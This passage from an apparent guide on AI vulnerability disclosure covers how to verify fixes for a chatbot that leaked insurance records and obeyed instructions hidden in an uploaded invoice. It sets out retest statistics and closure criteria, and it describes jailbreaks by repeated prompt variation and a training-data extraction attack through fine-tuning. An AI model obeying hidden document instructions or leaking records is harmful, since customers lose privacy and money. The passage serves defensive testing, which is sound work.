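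Separate deadlines work better than a single long one. In the insurer's case, the software company must restrict the query function by 4 December 2026, and the AI company must publish its measurements by 29 January 2027. A 90-day embargo that starts on 6 November ends on 4 February. By then the leak should have stopped, and other developers can learn that they need a similar access check. If the model still follows instructions in hidden text, the insurer and the tester can describe the weakness and the defence without giving the wording that worked.

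The parties should be able to change the date for good reason. If criminals are already using the flaw, customers need a warning at once. If a repair is a few days from release, a short extension does more good than harm.

### When a fix counts as proven

The access check is the easier repair to verify, because it is ordinary code that should give the same answer every time. The test database contains 200 invented policyholders, and the tester has three of their accounts. From each account, the tester can request every other policyholder's record directly, which makes 3 × 199 = 597 requests. The query function should refuse them all. It should still return each policyholder's own record, since a function that refused every request would pass the first test.

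A repair that changes how the model behaves, such as retraining or new instructions, calls for statistics. If the attack still works with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above the bound, a run of *n* failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

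| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Testing time at 30 requests a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 13 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 40 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 6 hours 40 minutes |

The times assume four requests per trial, as in the earlier experiment. The Wilson interval gave a slightly higher limit of 3.7% for 100 failures because it is two-sided, which leaves only 2.5% for error at the upper end.

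Even a 1% success rate may be too high if an attacker can upload invoices all day, so the insurer should choose the number of trials based on how often an attacker could try and how much one success would cost.

The bound also applies only to the attack that the tester repeated. Suppose the software company adds a filter that blocks the exact sentence hidden in the invoice. The original attack now fails 300 times out of 300, and the formula gives an upper bound of 1%. A dishonest garage could change a few words and still succeed 40% of the time. Another 3,000 trials of the old invoice would not reveal this, because the filter would block every one.

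Ahmed and colleagues got past the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by submitting random variations of one instruction until one worked. This took 258 attempts for the first Harry Potter book, while GPT-4.1 took 5,179. If every variation had the same chance of success, roughly 1 in 258 for Claude, a retest with 100 variations would miss the weakness about two times in three for Claude and 98 times in 100 for GPT-4.1. These are rough estimates because each comes from a single run.

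The tester can partly deal with this by generating 300 new wordings with a fixed method and trying each once. If they all fail, the 3/*n* rule puts the success rate for that method's wordings below 1%. But an attacker doesn't choose wordings at random and will keep whatever seems to work.

A retest also needs testers who took no part in the first test and haven't seen the fix. The original tester is likely to try variations on the attack that worked, and the software company knows mainly about the attack it has blocked. New testers may try a different language or another way of getting text into the prompt.

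In the extraction case, OpenAI's patch stopped the repetitive prompt, but Nasr and colleagues had also developed a second attack that used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 model reproduced training text in about 24% of its answers, compared with 0.3% for the ordinary version. A retest that only repeated the original prompt would have missed the second attack. The researchers thought this attack would be harder to stop without major changes to the service.

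When fresh attackers fail, the result shouldn't be reported as a percentage, because each attempt depends on what they learned from the last and so isn't an independent trial. The report should instead give the number of attackers, their experience, the hours they spent, their access and the approaches they tried. Two specialists who fail after a week provide better evidence than two beginners who give up after an hour.

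### Closing the insurer's finding

The company that made the repair shouldn't be the one to declare it successful. In the insurer's case, the test owner can close the record leak when all of these conditions hold:

- The version that customers use has the same configuration as the version that the tester retested.
- The query function refuses all 597 direct requests and still returns customers' own records.
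- The original invoice produces no leak in 300 trials.
- Three hundred new wordings produce no leak either.
- Two testers who are new to the case spend two days on the chatbot without obtaining another customer's record.
- The chief risk officer accepts the remaining risk in writing.

The numbers are illustrative. The direct requests matter most because their result doesn't depend on the model. All these conditions concern leaked records, so the AI company can't keep this finding open by refusing to retrain its model. Closing the finding doesn't affect the insurer's separate entries for the redirected payout and for the model's tendency to obey uploaded text.

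A closed finding may need to be reopened. If the software company gives the chatbot a new tool or changes how it queries records, the tester should repeat the direct requests and the original attack before customers use the new version. If the model changes, the tester should measure again how often it follows instructions in hidden text, even if the access check hasn't changed. To make retesting possible, the tester should keep the invoice, the prompts and the scoring rule in encrypted storage after deleting the rest of the transcripts, and the insurer should amend the 90-day deletion rule to allow this.
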